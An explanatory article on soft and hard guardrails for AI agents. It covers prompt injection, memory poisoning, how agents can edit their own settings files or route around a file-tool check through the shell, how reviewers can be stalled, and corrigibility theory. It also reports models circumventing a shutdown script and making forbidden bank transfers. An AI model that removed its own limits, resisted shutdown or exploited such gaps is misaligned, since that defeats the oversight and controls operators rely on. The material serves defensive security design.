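# Soft and hard guardrails on AI systems, and whether a breached system would remove its own constraints

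## What soft and hard guardrails are

Guardrails are limits on what an AI system may say or do. A chatbot that declines to help forge a passport has a guardrail, and so does a customer-service program that cannot pay out more than a fixed sum. The chatbot declines because of a tendency it acquired in training, and its limit lasts as long as that tendency does. Separate software enforces the payment limit by rejecting any larger payment the program requests.

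A soft guardrail is a limit that depends on the model's learned or prompted disposition to follow it. A hard guardrail is a limit enforced from outside the model by a mechanism the system cannot change or bypass. Attackers often get past soft guardrails, and many AI systems can now edit files, run programs and use passwords. A system that an attacker has taken over might therefore be able to switch off any remaining limits within its reach.

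### Models, agents and harnesses

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. On its own, it does nothing beyond producing text. It becomes an agent when software connects its output to tools, so that the text it generates can run code, search a database or send a message, and the result returns to the model as text for the next step. This software, called the harness, passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and can check or block them.

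Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, illustrate the loop with a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, asks the user to choose, looks up what is in the pantry and orders the rest. At each step *t* the model *f* produces an action *a*ₜ as a random draw:

*a*ₜ ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

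Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr*ₜ₋₁ is the record of every earlier action and its result, and *M*ₜ is the agent's stored memory, which includes the developer's standing instructions. The formula shows two reasons why a firm limit is awkward to build into a model. The model samples each action, so the same inputs can lead to different actions. There is also no separate input for rules, so an instruction never to order alcohol goes in as text alongside everything else, including recipes from strangers' websites.

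A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its training or instructions forbid. The word comes from phones and games consoles, whose owners removed the maker's restrictions from the device. Jailbreaking a language model ordinarily changes only the input, not the model itself. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as a recipe page, and the system follows them as if they came from its user or developer. If the planted text gets into an agent's stored memory, it can also steer later sessions, which Siu and colleagues call memory poisoning.

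Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programs used to paste a visitor's text straight into a database command, so carefully written text could become part of the command. Programmers fixed this by setting the command's structure first and adding the visitor's text afterwards, where the database treats it purely as data. This works because the grammar of the database language lets software tell commands from data. English has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that something outside the model has to separate instructions from data.

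### Where a limit can sit

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. A shop might want this rule to hold for a customer-service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds, both when a fraudster attacks the agent and when the agent makes a mistake. The shop could put the rule in at least seven places.

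The deepest guardrail is the model's own training. Developers show a model examples of good answers, or reward the answers that people prefer, until it tends to decline certain requests. The learned parameters then determine whether it declines. The developer can change them with more training, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. The agent normally can't edit its own parameters, but an attacker doesn't need to edit them, because a different input can bring out a different answer. Trained refusal suits broad prohibitions, such as refusing to help build weapons, but hardly anyone would use it to enforce a $50 threshold.

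The shop would more likely write the rule into the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that developers place ahead of every conversation. Developers can add or rewrite a line there in seconds. But the model still has to apply the line, which competes with all the other text in the model's input. Labels and delimiters that mark some text as mere data help a little; *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes them as useful hardening that cannot replace access control or external enforcement. Some standing instructions come from the agent itself. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that notes each agent wrote to a memory file became part of the model's input in the next session.

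A safety classifier is a separate learned model that screens inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those it judges harmful. *From Shield to Target* (2026) distinguishes two designs. In one, the classifier computes a harm score and compares it with a fixed threshold to reach a verdict. In the other, a second language model writes an analysis of the proposed action and ends with a verdict. According to *Tether* (2026), many commercial harnesses use such a reviewer to check commands before they run. The operator chooses the reviewing model and its settings. The agent usually cannot change either, but it writes much of the text that the reviewer reads.

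At an approval step, the harness stops the agent until a person permits the action. Because the person decides, the important design choice is what triggers the request for approval. Hong and colleagues contrast confirmation triggered by a rule, where the software halts every ticket cancellation, with confirmation initiated by the model, where the model judges when to ask. The customer or manager sees the same confirmation box in both cases, but when the model initiates it, the step is only as reliable as the model's disposition to ask.

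Checks in code need no judgement. An ordinary program tests each tool call before passing it on. In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, an airline's software confirms that a ticket belongs to the customer who is asking before it cancels the ticket. For the shop, the program would reject any amount over 50 that has no approval on file. Anyone who can edit that program, or the settings it reads, can change the rule, and on a developer's laptop that may include the agent.

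With access rights, the service that holds a resource controls who can use it. Siu and colleagues draw these rights as a graph of permissions that links user A to A's calendar but not to B's. They note that databases and operating systems have long worked this way. The shop could limit its agent's account to refunds of up to $50 and leave larger ones to a manager's account. The service's administrator sets those rights, and the agent can change them only if somebody has given its account administrator powers.

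A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts what an agent's actions can reach. Whoever launches it chooses which files and network addresses are available, and the operating system, or software that simulates a separate machine, enforces those limits. Sandboxes are strong but coarse. One can cut the agent off from the payment system entirely, but if it leaves the connection open, it can't allow a $40 refund and block a $400 one.

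### Two questions behind one word

The terms "soft" and "hard" combine two distinctions. One is whether a learned judgement or a fixed rule makes the decision. The other is whether the system could rewrite or bypass whatever makes it. A guardrail can be soft in one sense and hard in the other, so guardrails don't all fit on a single scale from trained refusal to the sandbox.

| | Within the agent's reach | Outside the agent's reach |
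|---|---|---|
| **Learned judgement decides** | Instructions in a memory file that the agent can edit | Trained refusal; a classifier on a separate server |
| **Fixed rule decides** | A $50 limit in a settings file that the agent can edit | A $50 limit in the payment service |

A limit stored in a settings file is a soft guardrail if the agent can raise the number in the file, because the limit then lasts only as long as the agent is disposed to leave the file alone. People easily mistake it for a hard guardrail because plain code reads the number and checks against it. Li and colleagues found that such files are often exposed. In "bypass" permission mode, each of the three coding agents wrote to its own settings file, and Gemini CLI also did so in a stricter mode, in five runs out of five for each configuration. The experiment showed that the agents could write to the files, but not that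 the programs then adopted the new settings.

A classifier on a separate server falls between soft and hard. The agent cannot edit it, and cannot skip it if the harness sends every action through it, so the enforcement is hard. But the decision is still soft, because the classifier makes a learned judgement about text that an attacker may have shaped. It deserves more trust than a line in a prompt and less than a check that compares two numbers.

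Trained refusal is in the right-hand column of the table for a similar reason, since the agent cannot ordinarily rewrite its parameters. That gives it little protection, because an attacker manipulates those same parameters through the input. A limit is hard only if both answers are right.

Whether a guardrail is hard also depends on whose reach is meant. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that a guard around a single agent protects the agent's owner, who runs the guard and can turn it off. Such a guard may be hard with respect to the agent but no obstacle to the owner. If the concern is that a hijacked agent could remove its own limits, the relevant reach is the agent's, which includes everything its passwords and accounts allow.

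### The reference monitor test

Computer security has had a test of hardness since 1972. The US Air Force had commissioned a panel to work out how people with different security clearances could share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the result. Earlier security work had mostly aimed to keep outsiders out, but the panel's main concern was the "malicious user", somebody with legitimate access who could write programs on the machine and might "modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls". An AI agent under an attacker's control is in much the same position, because it is already inside, it can write programs, and the controls are software too.

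Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a file, a device or another program with a list of what the user behind the attempt may do. It had to meet three conditions:

1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter it, its verdicts are worth nothing. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) adds that this covers alteration by hand as well as by program.
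2. It must always be invoked. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves meet the other two conditions.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial Honeywell computer of the day running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the conditions either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it repeatedly.

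Li and colleagues graded eleven kinds of agent defence on the same three conditions. Rules in the system prompt met none of them. Training a model to rank the developer's instructions above other text partly met the condition of being difficult to bypass and failed the other two. Hooks, which are checks that the harness runs on each tool call, met the conditions on bypassing and tampering and partly met the one on verification. A sandbox around the whole agent met all three.

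Those grades apply to mechanisms in principle, and a particular installation can do worse. Gemini CLI's tool for writing files blocks writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands, has no such check. Li and colleagues gave a real model a task that called for a file outside the folder, with no attacker involved. The model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The file tool's check was sound and the agent could not tamper with it, but it covered only one of the two ways to write a file, so it failed the condition that a monitor must always be invoked.

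*Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor for tool calls designed to meet all three conditions. ARM is the only route from the model to the tools. It runs as a separate process, and the agent cannot modify its rules. Its policy consists of four layers of fixed logic that engineers can test one at a time, and any layer can block a call. Whether ARM is the only route depends more on the installation than on the software. If the same agent had a shell with its own route to the tools, some calls could bypass ARM.

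Classifiers do worst on verification. Engineers can prove that a short program correctly compares every possible amount with 50. They can only test a neural network on a sample of inputs, and passing those tests doesn't show how it will behave on the rest. Anderson had already made this point about teams hired to break into computers, arguing that a failed break-in leaves a system's security unknown.

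### Other names for the split

Papers from the same year draw the line between soft and hard guardrails in different places. Hong and colleagues divide the guardrails around a model into neural and symbolic. Neural guardrails use a learned model somewhere in the decision and can make violations less likely. Symbolic guardrails apply explicit rules in code and can rule some violations out. This division is based only on what makes the decision, so a $50 limit in a settings file counts as symbolic even if the agent can edit the file, which makes the limit soft.

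Hyland-Wood and colleagues distinguish intrinsic guardrails, which shape what a model is disposed to do, from external ones, which limit what an agent is able to do. This is close to the distinction between soft and hard guardrails, except that they count learned classifiers as intrinsic even though a classifier can be a separate program. Narisetty and colleagues draw a similar distinction between in-band and out-of-band guardrails, terms borrowed from telephone engineering. They also group classifiers with the model, because injected text can mislead a guardrail model just as it can mislead the agent.

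*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses "hard" and "soft" differently. Its hard constraints block an action before or while it runs, its soft constraints apply to partial or completed actions, and its escalation constraints call in a person. Software outside the prompt enforces all of them, so a soft constraint in *SARC* could be a hard guardrail as defined above. Factory safety has another usage, in which a hard barrier is a fence and a soft barrier is a light curtain, which halts the machine when a hand breaks the beam.

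Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) may state the distinction most plainly in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, as one between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Rewards and penalties in training encourage compliance, while a separate layer that checks actions and can reject them enforces it. This distinction doesn't address whether the system can reach its own guardrails, which becomes a pressing question when an agent is hijacked.

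### What has to fail before the money goes out

Suppose a fraudster writes to the shop's agent and asks for a $400 refund that no manager has approved.

When the rule is in the prompt, the only safeguard is the model's adherence to a line of text. The fraudster's message might override that line, or the harness might drop it when shortening a long conversation. The harness then issues the refund as it would any other. The rule can fail even without a fraudster, since Hong and colleagues found violations in 20% to 78% of tasks when rules were only in the prompt.

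With a classifier in place, the refund goes through only if the agent requests it and the classifier allows it. If the first happens with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the risk is *pq* only if the two failures are independent. Here one message may cause both, so *q* should be replaced by the probability that the classifier errs given that the agent has already been fooled, which could be much larger. Li and colleagues found that the model that reviews actions for Codex CLI receives the agent's own justification along with the action, and that the reviewer's verdict goes into a file the agent can write to. They did not try to trick the reviewer into approving anything harmful.

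A reviewer can also fail to answer. *From Shield to Target* describes hidden text that keeps a reasoning guardrail analysing without reaching a verdict. The harness then determines what happens to the refund. Li and colleagues fed five kinds of broken or missing reply to the monitors of Claude Code and Codex CLI, and all ten combinations blocked the action. With a harness like those, a stalled reviewer would stop the shop from paying refunds.

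If the limit is instead stored in a settings file that the agent can edit, the fraudster has to get the agent to change 50 to 5,000, and the harness has to load the new value. The code then correctly compares 400 with 5,000 and approves. Only the model's disposition not to touch the file protected the money. The shop can fix this easily by moving the file to where the agent's account can't write, which makes the same line of code a hard guardrail.

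In the payment service, the limit holds even if the fraudster controls every word the model produces. The agent asks for $400 and gets an error. For the money to go out, something other than the model has to fail. The service might have a bug, a manager might approve without reading, or the agent might find a manager's password on the machine. The last possibility is realistic. When Li and colleagues asked agents to read a secret from another running program, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four.

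The shop can also lose the $400 without any failure in the system. The fraudster can ask for eight refunds of $50, and the service pays each one because none is above $50. Marra and colleagues observe that an enforcing layer guarantees only what its specification covers, and that some requirements, such as a courteous tone, cannot be specified at all. A limit on the total refunded per order can be specified, and the shop should have set one.

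## Why a breached system might remove its own constraints

In the refund example, the fraudster told the shop's agent to raise the limit in the settings file from 50 to 5,000, and it did. A fraudster who didn't know about the file might get the same result. If the agent was trying to pay $400, ran into the limit and could open the file, it might raise the limit without being told to, as a step towards making the payment.

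A breach here means any jailbreak or prompt injection that gets a system to act against its training or instructions. The argument that a breached system would remove its own constraints has four premises.

1. The system pursues a goal.
2. A guardrail blocks a cheaper or more reliable route to that goal.
3. The system can act on the place where the guardrail sits, which may be a prompt, a memory file, a settings file, training data or the model's weights (its learned parameters).
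4. Only another soft guardrail kept the system from doing so, and the breach has disabled that one.

If all four hold, the system has a reason to remove the guardrail and nothing left to stop it. Pursuing a goal here means picking actions that tend to bring about some result, and trying others when the first ones fail, which requires no feelings. Having a reason means that removal would make the result more likely. The argument establishes an incentive, but experiments are needed to show whether real systems act on it.

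Premise 3 fails for a limit inside the payment service but holds for a number in a file the agent can edit. The breach matters for premise 4. Developers can train a model to leave its own settings alone, or put that rule in the prompt, but then one soft guardrail is protecting another. *Parallax* (2026) notes that prompt guardrails run on the same computation as the threats they are meant to stop, so an input that defeats a refusal may also defeat the rule against editing settings.

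### How a short breach becomes a lasting one

A jailbreak changes only the model's input, so its effect ordinarily ends with the conversation, and the next user gets the same model with the same limits. But if the system changes a stored rule during that conversation, the change remains after the conversation ends.

How long a constraint stays removed depends on where it was stored. An instruction that drops out of the running prompt comes back when the harness reloads the prompt, unless the agent has edited the source file. Memory poisoning lasts into later sessions and, according to *Parallax*, turns the agent into "a latent threat". A changed settings file stays changed until somebody notices, and security researchers found a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, that allowed this kind of change. Tampering through training data takes longer to have an effect. If a developer trains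 the next model on records of the agent's work, text planted in those records could weaken a later model's refusals. Few deployed agents can change their own weights, but The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that people who download open models can now remove the guardrails with very little effort.

After such a change, nobody has to attack the system again. In the shop's next session, the model may behave well, but an honest customer's mistaken request for $400 will still go through because the limit has been raised. That conversation will show no signs of an attack.

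### The incentive in numbers

Suppose an agent earns 100 points if it completes a task and nothing if it fails. It succeeds 40% of the time with the guardrail in place and 90% of the time without it. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

Let *c* be the cost of removing the guardrail and *r* the agent's learned reluctance to do so, both in points. Leaving the guardrail alone is worth 40 points on average. Removing it is worth 90 − *c* − *r*. Removal comes out ahead when

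*c* + *r* < 50.

Editing one line of a file takes almost no effort, so *c* is close to zero and the decision depends only on the agent's reluctance, *r*. At *r* = 80, removal is worth 10 points and the agent leaves the guardrail in place. If a breach cuts *r* to 10, removal is worth 80 points and the agent removes the guardrail. Lowering *r* below 50 is enough, even if some reluctance remains and the agent gains no new ability or password.

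A hard guardrail instead acts on *q*, the chance that an attempt at removal succeeds. The expected gain from trying is 50*q*, so at *q* = 0 the agent has nothing to gain, however little reluctance remains. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) makes the same point about human override: the value of weakening it is an incentive only when some worthwhile step is available, and is otherwise just a "regret". However, the agent acts on its own estimate of *q*, so if it wrongly thinks it can succeed, it may still try, and may break other things in the process.

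The gain is also larger if the edit lasts beyond one task. If it would help with ten similar tasks, the gain is 500 points, which outweighs a one-off reluctance of 80 even without a breach. This applies only to an agent that considers later tasks when it chooses, so it would not apply to one that handles a single request and stops.

Language models don't do this arithmetic. The example also assumes that a large enough gain can outweigh reluctance, which a designer could try to prevent. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a framework by Nayebi that ranks objectives lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. No gain on a lower objective can then make up for a loss on a higher one, so if leaving guardrails alone ranked first, the 50 points would not outweigh it.

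### Limits as obstacles and limits as values

The general form of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), he argued that advanced systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and improve its own workings. He called these drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". For example, a robot built only to win at chess has a reason to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play once it is off.

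Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, describes two ways to stop a system from rewriting itself. One is to put operating-system barriers around its code, which is roughly a hard guardrail. The other is to give it a kind of revulsion at the thought of changing itself, which is roughly a soft one. Omohundro expected both to fail against a capable enough system, which would treat them as "problems to solve" and might, for instance, build a second program to do what its revulsion kept it from doing itself.

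Yet the same talk predicts that a system will strongly protect its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve its goals. If that function were changed, the system's future self would work for something else. Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. That is a disaster by the agent's original goals, so it has strong reason to protect those goals from tampering.

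Which of the two predictions holds depends on whether the limit is part of what the agent values. Suppose one refund agent's goals include never paying without approval. Raising the limit to 5,000 would be worse by those goals, so the agent has reason to leave the file alone, and even to repair it if someone else has changed it. If another agent's only goal is to close complaints, the limit is just an obstacle to it. As long as neither can reach the file, the two may behave identically, and the shop could watch its agent for a year without learning which kind it has.

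Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model the distinction mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses the version of itself that will act next. The outcome depends on how the agent values the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have by then, so it does best by installing one that gives every situation the top score. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess-playing agent does this through a bug in its text interface and no longer cares about chess. An "ignorant" agent leaves the effects of self-modification out of its predictions, so it is indifferent to them and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts those effects and judges them by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues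 prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every later version it chooses will also act optimally by the original function. A realistic chess agent won't use the bug, because an agent content with any result would win fewer games.

The proof covers only what is in the utility function. Designers often make a learning agent take occasional random actions so that it doesn't settle too early on a wrong picture of the world. These actions lower its expected score, and Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them. It will also resist designers who want to correct a mistaken utility function. By the same reasoning, the agent keeps its goal but discards a limit that its designers added outside the utility function.

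Jailbreaks complicate this picture because a language model has no separate utility function to protect. The text it reads partly determines which of its learned tendencies govern its behaviour. A rule against paying without approval might function as a value in an ordinary conversation but as an obstacle once an attacker's message has influenced the model. Omohundro's book lover would anticipate the arsonist's suggestion and guard against it, whereas a language model's behaviour may change just from reading the suggestion.

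### Designing an agent that accepts its limits

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked what goals would lead an agent to accept correction. They call an agent corrigible if it lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive them, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control as it changes itself or builds new systems.

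In one model of the problem, an agent acts, its programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. It earns its usual score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the usual score is 100 and the chance of a press is 50%. By giving up 10 points, the agent can deceive the programmers and cut that chance to 10%. Honest work then earns 50 + 0.5*c* on average, and deception earns 81 + 0.1*c*, so deception scores higher whenever *c* is below 77.5. If *c* is too high, the agent has a reason to get itself shut down instead. The less effort interference takes, the closer *c* has to be to exactly 100, and editing a settings file takes about as little effort as any interference could.

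One remedy is to give the agent, on shutdown, the score it would otherwise have expected to get. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't give up any of its usual score to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, but it also won't give up any to keep the button working. If it is writing control software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey a shutdown signal takes any extra effort, it will leave that part out. An agent that is indifferent to its guardrails has no reason to attack them, but it might remove one to save a little effort.

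They were also sceptical of penalties for tampering, since a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for forms of tampering that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", which is much like a hijacked agent behind a hard guardrail. They were concerned about machines cleverer than their designers, which might find a gap nobody else had seen. Their warning applies more to a sandbox with thousands of components than to a payment service that compares two numbers, which leaves few gaps for a refund agent to find.

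*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a reason for an agent to keep its off switch working, which is that a person's decision about whether to use the switch gives the agent useful information. In the paper, a robot's goal is to do what is good for a person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

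A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by asking a person first, and it loses whenever the person stops it by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is the best choice for such a robot only if the person is perfectly rational. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in a self-driving car carrying a toddler. They also note that their model assumes the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

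The game also shows how a breach could work on an agent that defers to people. Suppose the person decides wrongly at a fixed rate. With the 60% belief above, waiting remains best until that rate reaches 40%. If a message convinces the robot that the action is 99% likely to be good, waiting stops being best at an error rate of 1%. An attacker can therefore stop the robot from deferring by making it very sure of what people want, or by persuading it that the person at the switch is confused, without turning it against anyone.

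Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that programming errors in how a robot models human preferences can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proved that when a robot and a person each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. Carey suggested looking for designs that depend on one small verified module instead of an entirely correct model of human preferences. Anderson set a similar requirement for the reference monitor in 1972.

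Other designs try to make the limit itself the goal. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes systems whose goal is to be shut down, so that one that escapes control would shut itself down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter a goal so that the agent shuts down on command and neither prevents nor causes the command. But a goal that exists only in a model's dispositions is a soft guardrail, and it needs testing against attackers like any other.

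### Objections

A chatbot without tools can't change anything, so premise 3 fails for such a system. *Security boundary*, a page on which the bug-bounty programme 0DIN grades reports of AI flaws, rates a plain guardrail jailbreak as low severity and notes that it involves no tools or access to other systems. But people go wrong when they treat a model's record as a chatbot as evidence about the same model with tools.

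Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared models with and without tools in a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into parts. Without tools, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B never broke the rules in its answers, and the smaller Mistral 7B did so in up to 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. With a transfer tool and no attacker, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers in response to 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones. For Mistral, the figures were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model without tools refused to move $2,000, and the same model with the tool sent two payments of $1,000. The experiment shows that a refusal in words can be poor evidence about actions. However, both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so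 we can infer little about current agents from these rates. The models also worked around the limit without altering it.

A second objection is that most jailbreaks make a model obey a person without giving it a goal of its own. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people entitled to direct it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. A jailbroken model looks submissive. It finishes once it has written the forbidden text, and it might obey its real operator just as readily if told to stop.

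But premise 1 doesn't require the goal to originate in the system. When an agent works over many steps, the attacker's request supplies the goal and the agent decides how to achieve it. The objection does weaken evidence from cases where an attacker orders an agent to edit its settings and it complies, because those cases show only obedience. A case supports the argument only if the agent itself chose the edit as a means to the goal.

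Learned restraint may also partly survive a breach. Training spreads it across a model's weights, and a message that unlocks one kind of request needn't unlock the rest. Lumenova AI (2025), a vendor that runs its own jailbreak tests, says that a model jailbroken for one target may still refuse others. The claim is plausible, but it is general and the company gives no rates. In the numerical example, the guardrail would still hold if a breach cut the reluctance from 80 to 60.

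Partial restraint is hard to rely on. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, warns that an agent may give a safe final answer while its planning, memory or tool use remains compromised. The agent may therefore show restraint in its answer but not when it edits a file. Repeated opportunities also make an edit more likely. Suppose restraint prevents the edit on 95% of occasions and the agent meets 20 independent occasions. The chance of at least one edit is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a single edit can remove a stored rule.

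In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help the agent reach its goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise decline to take a step that would help with one of them. As evidence that language models have such competing concerns, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research.

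Premise 4 is meant to answer this. Under that premise, competing values normally hold the agent back, but the breach has disabled the relevant ones. The argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that breaches disable those values. Thorstad also mainly disputes a much bigger claim, that AI systems would seize enough power to cause an existential catastrophe. Editing a settings file requires far less disregard for everything else. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence either way, because it was a chat reply, and Yu and colleagues found a wide gap between what models say in chat and what they do.

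Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, but that this idea may predict little unless one knows the agent's goals. This is less of a problem for the shop, which knows what its agent is for and which limit stands in the way, and so can check premises 1 to 3 before deploying it.

### Whether the attacker or the task supplies the goal

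When an attacker supplies the goal, the breach both gives the agent that goal and weakens the restraint that would have stopped the agent from pursuing it. The risk depends on how often attacks succeed and what the agent can access. Better attack detection and training that makes the model harder to fool both reduce this risk.

Premise 4 needs rewriting when the goal comes from the system's own task, because there may have been no breach. The reluctance only has to be weaker than the pull of the task, because training never made it strong or because the instructions were unclear. A filter for malicious text finds nothing, since the request is honest. Examples include Yu and colleagues' transfers and incidents at OpenAI in 2026 in which agents crossed limits without being attacked.

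The wording of instructions can greatly affect whether a model resists shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut it to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

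Thorstad takes these results as only weak evidence of a general resistance to shutdown, which seems right. They look more like models finishing an assignment under unclear orders. But if a guardrail sits in a file the agent can edit, an agent finishing its assignment can remove it as effectively as a hijacked one. Clearer instructions help when the agent hasn't been hijacked, but they do little against an attacker, whose message can contradict them. Moving the guardrail out of the agent's reach works in both cases, because it makes premise 3 false no matter who supplied the goal.

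## What theory proves about learned and enforced limits

An agent can't change a guardrail that is out of its reach, but the guardrail may still fail at its job. The theorems about learned limits and filters are mostly negative. They show that, under certain assumptions, some input always gets through. For enforced limits, a theorem from 2000 describes which rules a monitor can guarantee. All of these results rest on assumptions that real systems meet to varying degrees.

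### How a long prompt can bring out a rare behaviour

Safety training usually makes bad behaviour rare but not impossible. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under their assumptions, an attacker can still bring out the behaviour with a long enough prompt.

They treat the model as a probability distribution *P* over text and split it into two parts:

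*P* = *α P*₋ + (1 − *α*) *P*₊

Here *P*₋ is an ill-behaved component, *P*₊ is a well-behaved one, and *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved one before any prompt. It is as if the model had learned from rude and polite authors and picked one at random to write each text, choosing a rude one with probability *α*. Training reduces *α*.

The theorem needs two more quantities, *γ* and *β*. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and *γ* is a negative number that the average score of *P*₋ never exceeds, whatever the prompt. The second, *β*, measures how quickly a text shows which component generated it. In text drawn from *P*₋, each new sentence must raise the logarithm of *P*₋/*P*₊ by more than *β* on average.

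Given all this, for any small margin *ε* there is a prompt after which the model's next sentence scores below *γ* + *ε* on average. The prompt needs at most about

(1/*β*) (log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences. The proof comes down to Bayes' rule. After a prompt *s*, the odds that the ill-behaved component is writing are

*α*/(1 − *α*) × *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*).

The first factor is fixed, but an attacker can make the second as large as needed by adding sentences that *P*₋ would be much more likely to write. The model's behaviour then approaches that of *P*₋.

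Suppose *α* is one in a million, each sentence of the prompt is ten times as likely under *P*₋ as under *P*₊, and *P*₋ always scores −1 while *P*₊ always scores +1. After six sentences the odds are even and the average score is about 0. After eight sentences the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of *P*₋ and the average score is about −0.98. With *β* at about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) and *ε* at 0.1, the formula gives 7.6 sentences.

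Further training that made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer would add only three sentences to the attacker's prompt, as would generating a thousand replies and keeping the best-behaved one. A system prompt helps more, since the attack has to grow in proportion to its length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals shift the odds back towards *P*₊, so the attacker has to write extra text to offset them.

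The same reasoning applies to a model that has learned to avoid editing a settings file. If training has left a component that would edit the file, and the other assumptions hold, some prompt will bring out that component.

### Where real models may differ

Any distribution can be split into two components, but the theorem also requires the ill-behaved one to stay bad after every possible prompt. A small chance of a single bad sentence isn't enough. For example, a model that swears once in a million replies and always apologises in the next sentence has no persistently rude component for a prompt to bring out. Training on attack prompts might also make a model violate the theorem's assumptions, by teaching it to refuse after the kind of text the proof relies on.

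The two components also have to remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. If *β* shrinks as the prompt grows, the attack may need far more text than the formula indicates. Real models accept only a limited amount of text, and Wolf and colleagues note that capping prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

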